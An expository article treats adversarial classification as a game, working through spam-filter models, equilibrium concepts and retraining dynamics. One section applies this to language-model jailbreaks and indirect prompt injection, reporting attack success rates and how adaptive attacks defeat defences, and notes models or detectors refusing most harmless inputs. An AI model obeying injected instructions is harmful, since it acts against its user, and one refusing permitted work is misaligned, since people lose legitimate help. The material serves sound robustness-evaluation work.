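# Adversarial classification as a game, and what it teaches about evaluating the robustness of language models

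## Adaptive attackers and the game theory needed to describe them

Adversarial classification is the task of sorting inputs into classes when someone alters the inputs to cause errors. Email spam is the standard example. Spammers reword their messages until they pass the filter, the filter's operators retrain it, and the spammers reword again. Malware scanners, systems that flag fraudulent payments and, more recently, the filters that AI companies put around large language models face the same problem. All of these are detectors, meaning classifiers that separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones. Much of the formal work on them goes back to *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), which modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and an adversary. Since then, most of the field's vocabulary has come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose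 results depend on what others choose.

### Why test accuracy says little here

Engineers usually judge a classifier by training it on one sample of data and measuring its accuracy on another. That accuracy predicts future performance well as long as future inputs come from the same source as the test sample. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can break this condition with a small change. The researchers trained a naive Bayes spam filter, a simple classifier that weighs the evidence from each word separately, on a public collection of emails. Then, without changing the filter, they let an attacker add to each spam message a single word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%. The share that got through after the attack varied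 widely across 100 random splits of the data (standard deviation 25 points), so the exact size of the damage is uncertain. The share of legitimate mail wrongly flagged as spam did not change, because the attacker has no reason to alter those messages.

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as new slang or December shopping habits. In machine learning, concept drift means any change over time in the process that generates the data. Dalvi and colleagues warned that the many existing methods for handling concept drift do not solve the adversarial problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift intrinsic when it comes from outside and performative when the deployed model's own predictions cause it. Attackers who learn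 to evade a spam, fraud or malware detector produce self-defeating performative drift, meaning that the better the detector handles a type of attack, the rarer that type becomes.

A standard drift alarm detects that the data have changed, but not whether the classifier caused the change. To test for this, Gower-Winter and colleagues ignore the real classifier for some of the inputs, label those inputs in an arbitrary checkerboard pattern, swap the labels at intervals, and check whether the incoming data shift with the swaps. The method worked well on simulated data. On a live security filter, it would require deliberately letting some attacks through, which few operators would want to do.

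In practice both kinds of drift happen at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ

Here θ is the deployed model and Dₜ(θ) is the data it receives at time t. D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that drifts independently of it, and αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets their proportions. In spam filtering, D(θ) is roughly the spam and Pₜ the legitimate mail. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) makes the same split by treating normal behaviour as random and set outside the game, while the attacker chooses how to behave.

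The formula also helps explain when regular retraining is enough. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining on the latest data keeps up with the changing data if the outside drift is slow and a small change to the model causes only a small change in how people respond. An attacker is likely to violate the second condition.

### A filter, an attacker and two tricks

Suppose a spammer knows two tricks, A and B, and a filter has time to check each message for only one of them. The spammer uses one trick per message. The filter catches the message if it checks for that trick and misses it otherwise.

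This is already a complete game with two players, the attacker and the defender, who runs the filter. Each player has two actions, and a strategy is a player's rule for choosing between them. A payoff is the number a player receives for each combination of actions. For a catch, the defender receives 1 and the attacker receives −1. For a miss, both receive 0. The two payoffs always sum to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. The defender's average payoff over many messages is the catch rate.

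Now say that every attack on record is of type A. An evaluator replays these attacks against a filter that always checks for A and finds that the filter catches 100% of them. This is a static evaluation, a test of a defence on a fixed set of attacks collected without regard to that defence.

Next, suppose the attacker can see that the filter always checks for A. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff against a given action of the opponent. Here the attacker's best response is B, so the catch rate is 0%. After a week of B, retraining switches the filter to B, and the attacker goes back to A. If the attacker always moves after the retraining, the filter catches nothing in any round, even though each new version would have scored 100% on the previous week's attacks. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee does not apply because the attacker's response is all or nothing.

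The defender can do better by randomising. A mixed strategy is a choice among actions made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the filter check for A with probability p, and let the attacker use A with probability q. The catch rate is then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = ½ this comes to ½ for every value of q, so the filter catches 50% whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker knows the odds. The individual coin tosses must stay secret, though. An attacker who learns which check will run on a given message can dodge it every time, and the catch rate falls back to zero.

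For other values of p, an attacker who knows the odds picks the trick the filter checks for less often, so the catch rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

| Filter's strategy | Catch rate on past attacks (all type A) | Catch rate against an attacker who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Always check for A | 100% | 0% |
| Check for A 70% of the time, B 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Check for each half the time | 50% | 50% |

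The two columns rank the filters in opposite orders, so someone who chose a filter by its static score would pick the one that does worst against an adaptive attacker.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 100% is how well the filter would have done against attacks that people have already tried. The 0% is how well the same filter does once an attacker studies it and adapts. The 50% is the most that a defender with these two checks can guarantee against any attacker, so it describes the situation as much as the filter. Tuning the odds cannot raise that guarantee, so a defender who finds it too low needs a filter that can check for both tricks. Readers are misled when a report gives the first figure and they take it for the second or third.

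### Equilibrium and exploitability

The solution to the two-trick game meets several of game theory's definitions of a sensible outcome. A minimax strategy is the one whose worst-case loss is smallest. For the filter, this means checking for each trick half the time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Here both sides randomise evenly; if the attacker favoured A even slightly, the defender would gain by always checking for A. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first, expecting the other to observe the commitment and choose the best response. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) stresses that a leader who can commit to a probability distribution has a stronger advantage than one who can commit only to a single action. The filter catches 50% of attacks if it commits to even odds, but 0%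 if it commits to checking for one trick, because the attacker will use the other.

The agreement between these concepts is a feature of finite two-player zero-sum games, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out. In a non-zero-sum game, where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, the concepts can come apart. They give a small example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

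| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player plays a, which does better than b in either column. The column player therefore plays c, and each gets 1. But suppose the row player commits publicly to tossing a fair coin between a and b. The column player now expects 0.5 from either column. By the usual convention, the column player breaks the tie in the row player's favour by picking d, and the row player averages 2.5.

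Most real detection problems are non-zero-sum. Blocking a legitimate email hurts the filter's owner without helping the spammer, and disguising a message takes the spammer effort without helping the filter's owner. The choice of solution concept can therefore change the recommended defence in practice, although it makes no difference in the two-trick game.

Exploitability links the theory to testing by measuring how much an opponent can gain by best-responding to a fixed strategy. For two-player zero-sum games, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes it as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff, which is the value of the game. The attacker's equilibrium payoff in the two-trick game is −0.5. Against a filter that always checks for A, the attacker can get 0, so that filter's exploitability is 0.5, or 50 percentage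 points of catch rate. The 70/30 filter has an exploitability of 20 points, and the even-odds filter has none.

Computing this takes an exact best response, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that nobody can compute one in large games. Instead, researchers train an opponent by trial and error and record how much it wins, or use a search that needs less computation and yields a lower bound. A weak attacker makes a defence look less exploitable than it is, so when an attack fails, the evaluator has to work out whether the defence was strong or the attacker was weak.

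### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attack success rate

Attackers of language models have far more than two tricks, since they can write any text. Two kinds of attack dominate the literature, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, so the user is the attacker and the developer is the defender. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. The user is usually the victim and may never see the injected text.

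Terminology varies somewhat. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) calls the third-party kind "indirect prompt injection" and uses "direct prompt injection" for users who try to override the application's own instructions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use "prompt injection" only for the third-party kind, which distinguishes the two sets of players.

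The usual score for both is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved under a stated attacker, budget and success criterion. In the two-trick game it is 100% minus the catch rate. For language models, each part of this definition has to be specified. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons fail because the rates being compared measure different things. Studies differ in which goals they sample, what the attacker knows, what resources it may use, who or what judges success, and how they combine repeated tries into one number.

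*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the last of these can matter. In the public contest it reports, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Even the most resistant model failed about once in 200 attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

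The gap between the two columns of the filter table also appears in language models. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time against an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Testers then wrote new attacks specifically for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern across most of 12 published defences.

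The two-trick game settles by assumption a number of things that a real evaluator has to decide. In order, they are:

1. What each side gains and loses, including the cost of blocking legitimate inputs and the cost to the attacker of disguising a malicious one.
2. Who commits first, and whether the other side sees the commitment before acting.
3. What each side knows about the other's payoffs, options and methods.
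4. Which changes the attacker can make to an actual file, email or prompt.
5. Whether to score the detector against past attacks or at equilibrium, and whether its threshold may be random.
6. For a language model, how to build an attacker that adapts to the particular defence.
7. How many attempts and how much computing power and human effort the attacker gets, and how to report the result.
8. Whether to train attacker and defender against each other, and what to conclude from a defence that survives.
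9. Whether jailbreaks and prompt injections meet the assumptions behind an equilibrium closely enough for anyone to rely on one.

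## Setting the payoffs: the 2004 spam filtering game

In the two-trick game, the spammer could disguise a message without penalty, and there was no legitimate mail for the filter to block by mistake. The 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues adds legitimate mail and a penalty for disguising spam. The players are a spammer and the owner of a filter. Each message is a list of features, such as whether each word in a vocabulary appears in it. The spammer can disguise spam by changing its features, but cannot alter legitimate messages or the mail on which the filter trains.

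### What each side gains and loses

The experiments used these payoffs:

| Outcome | Filter owner's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10 (−100 and −1,000 in other runs) | 0 |
| Legitimate message delivered | 1 | 0 |

The spammer subtracts the transformation cost from the last column. This cost is what an attacker gives up by changing an input, and here it is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. Dalvi and colleagues tried three versions. The spammer adds words at a cost of 1 each in the first, adds words at 0.1 per character in the second, and replaces words with synonyms at 1 per replacement in the third. Real spammers were adding words at the time. Fawcett's *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* (2003) describes them scattering common English words through their messages to get past filters that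 weigh words statistically.

A spammer who maximises this payoff leaves a message alone if the filter would deliver it anyway. Otherwise, the spammer finds the lowest-cost disguise that gets past the filter, and uses it only if it costs less than the gain from delivery, which is 20 − 0 = 20. This gain sets a limit of 20 words or 200 characters per message. The value of 20 is an assumption of the experiment, and only its ratio to the cost of a change affects what the spammer does.

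The same rule appears throughout the later literature. In an example from *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008), evasion is worth 5 to the attacker, who would therefore make a disguise that costs 3 but not one that costs 6. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the rule to people who adjust their own data to win a favourable decision, such as a place at a school. It also gives an example of a cost other than effort, in which a spammer could remove a malware link to make a message look innocent, but the message would then be useless.

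Hardt and colleagues call the 2004 game zero-sum, but the payoffs above don't always sum to zero. For instance, a delivered legitimate message is worth 1 to the filter's owner and 0 to the spammer.

Other payoffs suit other attacks. Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker keep the reward from an attack even when the defender detects it, and subtract a separate penalty for being caught. This payoff suits a malicious app that earns money for weeks before the app store removes it. It suits spam less well, since a blocked message earns nothing.

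### Finding the cheapest disguise

The filter in the 2004 experiments is again naive Bayes. For a message x with features x₁, x₂ and so on, it computes

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the message is spam. Each word adds to it or subtracts from it, depending on whether the word is more common in spam or in legitimate mail.

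The payoffs determine how high the odds of spam must be before blocking is worthwhile. Compared with delivering a message, blocking it gains the owner 1 − (−1) = 2 if it is spam and loses the owner 1 − (−10) = 11 if it is legitimate. The filter should therefore block when the odds of spam exceed 11/2 = 5.5, which is a probability of about 85%, or natural log odds of about 1.7.

Suppose a spam message has log-odds of 6.7. The spammer has to bring this down by at least 5.0 to get it delivered. Say that four words are available, priced at 0.1 per character, with invented figures for how far each one lowers the log-odds:

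| Word added | Cost | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| verb | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| syntax | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| phonology | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| linguistics | 1.1 | 3.6 |

No single word is enough. The lowest-cost combination that works is "verb" and "phonology", which together give a reduction of 5.1 at a cost of 1.3. Choosing words by reduction per unit of cost would lead the spammer to add "verb" and "syntax" first, which give only 4.7, and then "phonology", for a total cost of 1.9. Since delivery is worth 20, the spammer adds "verb" and "phonology" for a net gain of 18.7. If delivery were worth only 1, the spammer would send the message unaltered and let the filter block it.

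This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items with different weights and values to meet a target as cheaply as possible. In general it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the log-odds to whole steps and building up the answer word by word. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by at least w using only the first i words. If word i costs cᵢ and gives a reduction of gᵢ, then

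F(i, w) = min { F(i − 1, w), cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gᵢ) }

The first option skips word i and the second adds it. Skipping "linguistics" costs 1.3, the cost of the best combination of the other three words. Adding it costs 1.1 and leaves a reduction of 1.4, which "verb" supplies for another 0.4, for a total of 1.5. The spammer therefore skips "linguistics". When every word costs the same, the spammer doesn't need this calculation and can add the words with the largest reductions first.

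### How the filter allows for the disguise

Next, the filter's owner works out what the spammer will do and recalculates the probability of seeing each message. Legitimate mail hasn't changed, so only the probabilities for spam need revising. Write x′ for a message as it arrives. The revised probability is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unaltered. The filter then compares expected payoffs as before.

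To continue the example, let x be the original message and x′ the same message with "verb" and "phonology" added. Suppose that in a large batch of mail with no disguises, these counts would occur:

| Message | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4,000 | 5 | 800 to 1 | Block |
| x′ | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 | Deliver |

The spammer now turns all 4,000 copies of x into x′. The filter's owner, expecting this, revises the counts:

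| Message | Spam | Legitimate | Odds of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 5 | 0 | Deliver |
| x′ | 4,050 | 10 | 405 to 1 | Block |

The filter has swapped its two decisions. It now blocks x′ because most copies of it are disguised spam, and delivers x because a sensible spammer would no longer send it.

With a real vocabulary, x′ has far too many possible originals to check one by one. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for any version partway between the two. This lets the filter rule out most candidates quickly. In the experiments, it was enough to sum over the originals that differ from x′ by a single change.

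### Results on the Ling-Spam collection

The main test used Ling-Spam, a public collection that Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues describe in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000). It contains 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of the researchers received. Dalvi and colleagues split it into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, they obtained the counts below. The last column applies the payoffs to those counts.

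| Spammer's changes | Filter | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate blocked (of 2,412) | Average payoff per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Adds words | Naive Bayes | 481 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Adds words | Adversary-aware | 93 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Adds words, priced by length | Naive Bayes | 477 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Adds words, priced by length | Adversary-aware | 94 | 0 | 0.94 |
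| Swaps synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Swaps synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 | 1 | 0.88 |

Having no filter would earn 0.67 per message, slightly more than naive Bayes earns once the spammer adds words, because naive Bayes then catches no spam and still blocks two legitimate messages.

When the spammer adds words, the adversary-aware filter does almost exactly as well as naive Bayes does on unmodified mail. This is probably because it detects nearly every disguised message but still misses the 94 or so that get past naive Bayes without a disguise. Both sides do worse when the spammer substitutes synonyms instead. The spammer fails to disguise 73 messages because few words have suitable replacements, but the adversary-aware filter still misses 164. Naive Bayes would have caught at least 70 of those if they had not been modified.

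The adversary-aware filter also blocks fewer legitimate messages, for the same reason that the filter in the example starts delivering x. Some legitimate messages happen to look like undisguised spam, and they become less suspicious once the filter's owner expects spammers to use disguises.

How much damage a 20-word budget does depends heavily on the mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. To get half of the blocked spam past their naive Bayes filter, an attacker with no access to the filter had to add 112 words, while one who could first send it about 62,000 test messages had to add 29. On Ling-Spam, 20 words were enough for every message. This is probably partly because Dalvi and colleagues' spammer knows the filter's exact probabilities, and partly because legitimate mail that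 is all about linguistics gives a spammer unusually reliable words to borrow.

### Why blocking everything has to cost something

A filter that blocks every message catches all 481 spam messages under any attack. If filters were scored only on spam caught, this one would beat the adversary-aware filter.

The blocking threshold also depends on the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. If there were no penalty, so that blocking and delivering legitimate mail both had a payoff of 1, the threshold would be (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the best filter would block every message with any chance of being spam. With the penalty of 10, blocking everything gives an average payoff of −8.17 per message on Ling-Spam.

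The penalty for blocking a legitimate message depends on what the filter does with blocked messages. If the filter deletes them, Androutsopoulos and colleagues count one lost legitimate message as equal to 999 missed spam messages. If it returns them with a request to resend to a private address, the ratio is 9. If it only flags them in the inbox, the ratio is 1. In the 2004 payoffs, a penalty of 10 makes one blocked legitimate message as bad as 5.5 missed spam messages, because blocking a legitimate message scores 11 less than the correct decision and missing a spam message scores 2 less. A penalty of 1,000 raises the ratio to 500.5.

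On mail the spammer had not altered, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 increased the number of spam messages that naive Bayes missed from 94 to 165, reducing its catch rate from 80% to 66%. A catch rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the penalty, or at least with the share of legitimate messages blocked.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a model that, at one stage of its training, refused 100% of harmful prompts and 90% of harmless prompts in a particular encoding. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that some prompt injection defences rely on superficial cues such as particular words or topics, so a defence with a high rejection rate can be wrongly rejecting many harmless inputs.

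The harmless inputs in the test also have to resemble those the detector will receive in use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms by prompt injection detectors, including ProtectAI v2. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless data that software tools returned to an AI agent in one benchmark, and 66.9% in another. In the first benchmark, those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the agent's tasks. An evaluator who had checked only web pages and emails would have greatly underestimated how much this detector's false alarms disrupt an agent's work.

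### A filter tested against the attacker it expects

The 93 missed messages come from a test in which the spammer behaved as the filter's owner had assumed. The spammer knew the naive Bayes filter perfectly, found the optimal disguise against it, and did not know that the owner had since replaced it. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic and doubted that the approach would work against imperfect but persistent attackers. Dritsoula and colleagues also note that each player in this analysis adapts only once.

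In the example, the adversary-aware filter delivers x because its formula assumes that no spammer will send it. A spammer who does send x therefore gets it through without disguising it.

The same reasoning applies to the Ling-Spam results. Naive Bayes caught 481 − 94 = 387 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing. The spammer had a worthwhile disguise for each of these, since all 481 messages got through once words were added. The adversary-aware filter therefore assigns zero probability to any of those 387 arriving as unaltered spam, and would deliver them all. Dalvi and colleagues did not report this test, but their formula implies that a spammer who stopped using disguises would get at least 80% of the spam through. As in the two-trick game, the filter has switched to checking for B and the spammer goes back to A.

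An owner could reduce the problem by treating the spammer's behaviour as uncertain, so that the filter still assigns some probability to unaltered spam. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) built such a filter in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* and tested it against simulated spammers whose beliefs about the filter differed from those the owner assumed. As the difference grew, a filter that treated the assumed beliefs as certain became less accurate, while the accuracy of the one that allowed for uncertainty stayed above 87%.

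Dalvi and colleagues knew that a Nash equilibrium would show what happens when both sides keep adapting, but they set it aside for two reasons. The first was that it is hard to compute. With n words that are each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter can block or deliver each one, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. Four words give 65,536 filters, and ten words give more than 10³⁰⁸. They proved that an equilibrium always exists, and is comparatively easy to compute, when every change either costs one unit or is impossible. The second reason was that, even in this easier case, both players would need to know the exact probability of every message.

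Their second reason was that equilibrium strategies assume an opponent who plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic for spammers. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own filter, which assumes a spammer who always finds the disguise that reduces their payoff least. The difference is that their spammer plays optimally against an out-of-date filter.

### Repeated play and the oscillation

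Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. In each round:

1. The spammer trains a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter and uses it to choose which words to add.
2. The filter's owner works out the spammer's strategy from the same model and classifies the new mail with an adversary-aware filter.
3. A new naive Bayes model, trained on that mail and the filter's decisions, becomes the starting point for the next round.

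The adversary-aware filter had a higher payoff than plain naive Bayes in every round. But the filter and its adversary never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

The cause is that individual words gain and lose their usefulness to the spammer. Suppose "phonology" appears almost only in legitimate mail in round 1, so the spammer adds it to a lot of spam. The next model is trained on that mail, where the word is common in spam, so it no longer helps a message look legitimate. In round 2 the spammer uses other words instead. "Phonology" then appears almost only in legitimate mail again, so the model trained on round 2 treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer returns to it in round 3. The words used in round 2 go through the same cycle one round later.

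This depends on each new model being trained only on the latest round. If the training data also included older mail, it would still contain examples of spammers using "phonology", which would probably dampen the swings. Lowd and Meek tried something similar. They added 5,000 messages, in which the spam was disguised, to their original 500,000 and gave the new ones extra weight. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam under their strongest attack. After retraining, it blocked slightly more than it had before the attack. But the spammer in this test was still using the old list of words. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that owners can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find a new list.

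## Choosing who moves first: minimax, Nash and Stackelberg models

In the repeated version of the 2004 game, the filter's owner and the spammer took turns, each responding to the other's last move. A model can instead fix the order of moves and solve for the outcome. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) has both sides move at once. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the owner move first and lets the sender see the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) returns to simultaneous moves and corrects an error in the 2009 proof. The 2011 and 2012 papers use the same pair of cost functions, so their solutions can be compared directly.

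### Two cost functions and three solutions

The filter gives each message x a score, w·x, which is the sum of the message's features, each multiplied by a weight. It blocks the message if the score is positive. The owner chooses the weights w, and the sender changes each message xᵢ into x′ᵢ. With X′ standing for the whole altered batch of n messages, the costs are

Owner: F(w, X′) = Σᵢ aᵢ·ℓ_F(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

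Sender: S(w, X′) = Σᵢ bᵢ·ℓ_S(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n)·Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first term in each line is the loss from the filter's decisions. The owner's loss ℓ_F is high when the score disagrees with the true label yᵢ, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. In most versions the sender's loss ℓ_S is high when the score is high, because senders don't want their messages blocked. Each side can give some messages more weight than others through the numbers aᵢ and bᵢ.

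The owner's second term penalises large weights (‖w‖² is the sum of their squares), a standard way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The sender's second term, the transformation cost, grows with the square of the distance each message moves, and a high ρ penalises changes heavily.

The "sender" here is a single player that represents everyone who sends mail, honest or not. X′ is the owner's forecast of how the training mail would look after the sender's changes, so it is not a test set.

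A minimax owner picks the w that minimises the largest value F can take over all permitted X′. This ignores S, so it suits cases where the sender's only aim is to hurt the owner. Brückner and colleagues think it too pessimistic for most fraud and spam, which are non-zero-sum.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (w*, X*) in which w* minimises F given X*, and X* minimises S given w*. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the owner picks the w that minimises F(w, R(w)), where R(w) is the sender's best response to w. If the sender has several equally good responses, Brückner and Scheffer assume it picks the one worst for the owner, which is the opposite of the usual convention.

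### How far the sender moves a message

The best response is easy to work out when the sender's loss is simply the score (a linear loss) and every message has the same weight, bᵢ = 1/n. The sender then minimises, for each message separately,

w·x′ + (ρ/2)·‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives w + ρ(x′ − x) = 0, so

x′ = x − w/ρ  and  w·x′ = w·x − ‖w‖²/ρ

Suppose the filter uses two features, giving a weight of 2 to one typical of spam and −1 to one typical of legitimate mail, so ‖w‖² = 5. A spam message with feature values (1.5, 1) scores 3 − 1 = 2, and the filter blocks it. If ρ = 5, the sender moves the message to (1.1, 1.2), which scores 1, so the filter still blocks it. If ρ = 2, the sender moves it to (0.5, 1.5), which scores −0.5 and gets through.

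Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of the filter's decisions on unaltered mail. A static evaluation would therefore give the three filters below identical results. They differ once a sender with ρ = 5 responds to them:

| Weights | Score before | Reduction by sender | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Block |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Block |
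| (6, −3) | 6 | 9 | −3 | Deliver |

Tripling the filter's weights triples the score but multiplies the amount by which the sender reduces it by nine. Large weights make the filter look more confident, but the sender can also use them to find the changes that work best.

With a linear loss, every message's score falls by the same amount, whoever sent it, so the owner can allow for this in advance. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to keep a gap between two classes, normally with target scores of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for legitimate mail. Brückner and Scheffer show that the Stackelberg solution adds ‖w‖²/ρ to both targets. For the weights (2, −1) and ρ = 5, the targets become 2 and 0, and the sender's response lowers scores at those targets to 1 and −1. This solution is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins, and approaches an ordinary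 SVM as ρ grows.

Few honest senders write with a spam filter in mind. The logistic loss ℓ_S(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) models this better because it flattens out at low scores, where the message will get through anyway. With the same weights and ρ = 5, the sender lowers a score of 2 by about 0.77 but a score of −3 by only about 0.05.

### One feature, four filters

A smaller example shows how the solutions differ. Suppose every spam message has a single feature with value 3, the owner's loss is minus the score, and λ = ρ = 1. The owner's payoff (the negative of the cost) is then wx′ − w²/2, and the spammer's best response is x′ = 3 − w.

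An owner who ignores the spammer assumes x′ = 3 and chooses w = 3. At a Nash equilibrium, w is the best choice for the mail that arrives, so w = x′. Combined with x′ = 3 − w, this gives w = 1.5. A Stackelberg owner substitutes the spammer's response into the payoff before choosing w. The payoff is then 3w − 1.5w², which is highest at w = 1. The minimax calculation leaves out the spammer's costs, so the owner needs a limit on how much the spammer can change the feature. If the spammer could lower it no further than 0.2, the minimax choice would be w = 0.2.

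The table gives the owner's payoff for each filter against four kinds of mail:

| Filter | Unaltered mail (x′ = 3) | Mail from the Nash equilibrium (x′ = 1.5) | Best response to this filter (x′ = 3 − w) | Worst case (x′ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the spammer, w = 3 | 4.50 | 0.00 | −4.50 | −3.90 |
| Nash, w = 1.5 | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 | −0.83 |
| Stackelberg, w = 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.30 |
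| Minimax, w = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Each filter beats the others in the column that matches its own assumption, just as Dalvi and colleagues' filter beat naive Bayes against the spammer its owner expected.

The third column also shows the value of moving first. The Stackelberg filter relies less on the feature, so the spammer has less reason to change it, and the owner earns 1.50 instead of 1.13. When the spammer's best response is unique, as it is here, an owner who can commit never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium, because the owner can always commit to the Nash weights.

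### Where retraining leads

Owners who retrain their filters regularly don't directly solve for either a Nash equilibrium or a Stackelberg solution. Research on performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they meet, describes where repeated retraining can end up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) defines a model as performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. When the data change because an attacker best-responds, a stable filter and the mail it attracts form a Nash equilibrium, while an optimal filter is the Stackelberg solution.

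Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it is much easier to certify that a filter is stable than that it is optimal. An owner can check stability by training a new model on the mail that the current filter attracts and seeing whether it matches the current filter. Certifying that a filter is optimal requires knowing how senders would respond to every other filter the owner might have used.

Retraining does not always reach a stable filter, either. In the one-feature example with λ = 1, each round of retraining replaces w with 3 − w/ρ. Starting from the filter that ignores the spammer, the weights go as follows:

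| Attacker's cost parameter | Weight in successive rounds | Nash weight |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, ... | 2 |
| ρ = 1 | 3, 0, 3, 0, ... | 1.5 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 3, −3, 9, −15, ... | 1 |

All three games have an equilibrium, but retraining reaches it only when changes are penalized heavily enough. With ρ = 1, the filter alternates between two values forever, much as Dalvi and colleagues' filter did on Ling-Spam. Even with ρ = 2, retraining ends at the Nash filter, which has a payoff of 2.00, whereas committing to w = 1.5 would give 2.25.

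### Which versions a computer can solve

A Stackelberg problem has two levels, because the owner has to solve the sender's minimisation problem for each set of weights it considers before it can calculate its own loss. Such problems are NP-hard in general, even if every objective and constraint is linear. Most of the difficulty comes from the constraints on what the sender may do. As the weights change, the sender's best response can reach one of these constraints, which creates kinks in the owner's loss and makes optimisation methods that rely on a smooth slope fail.

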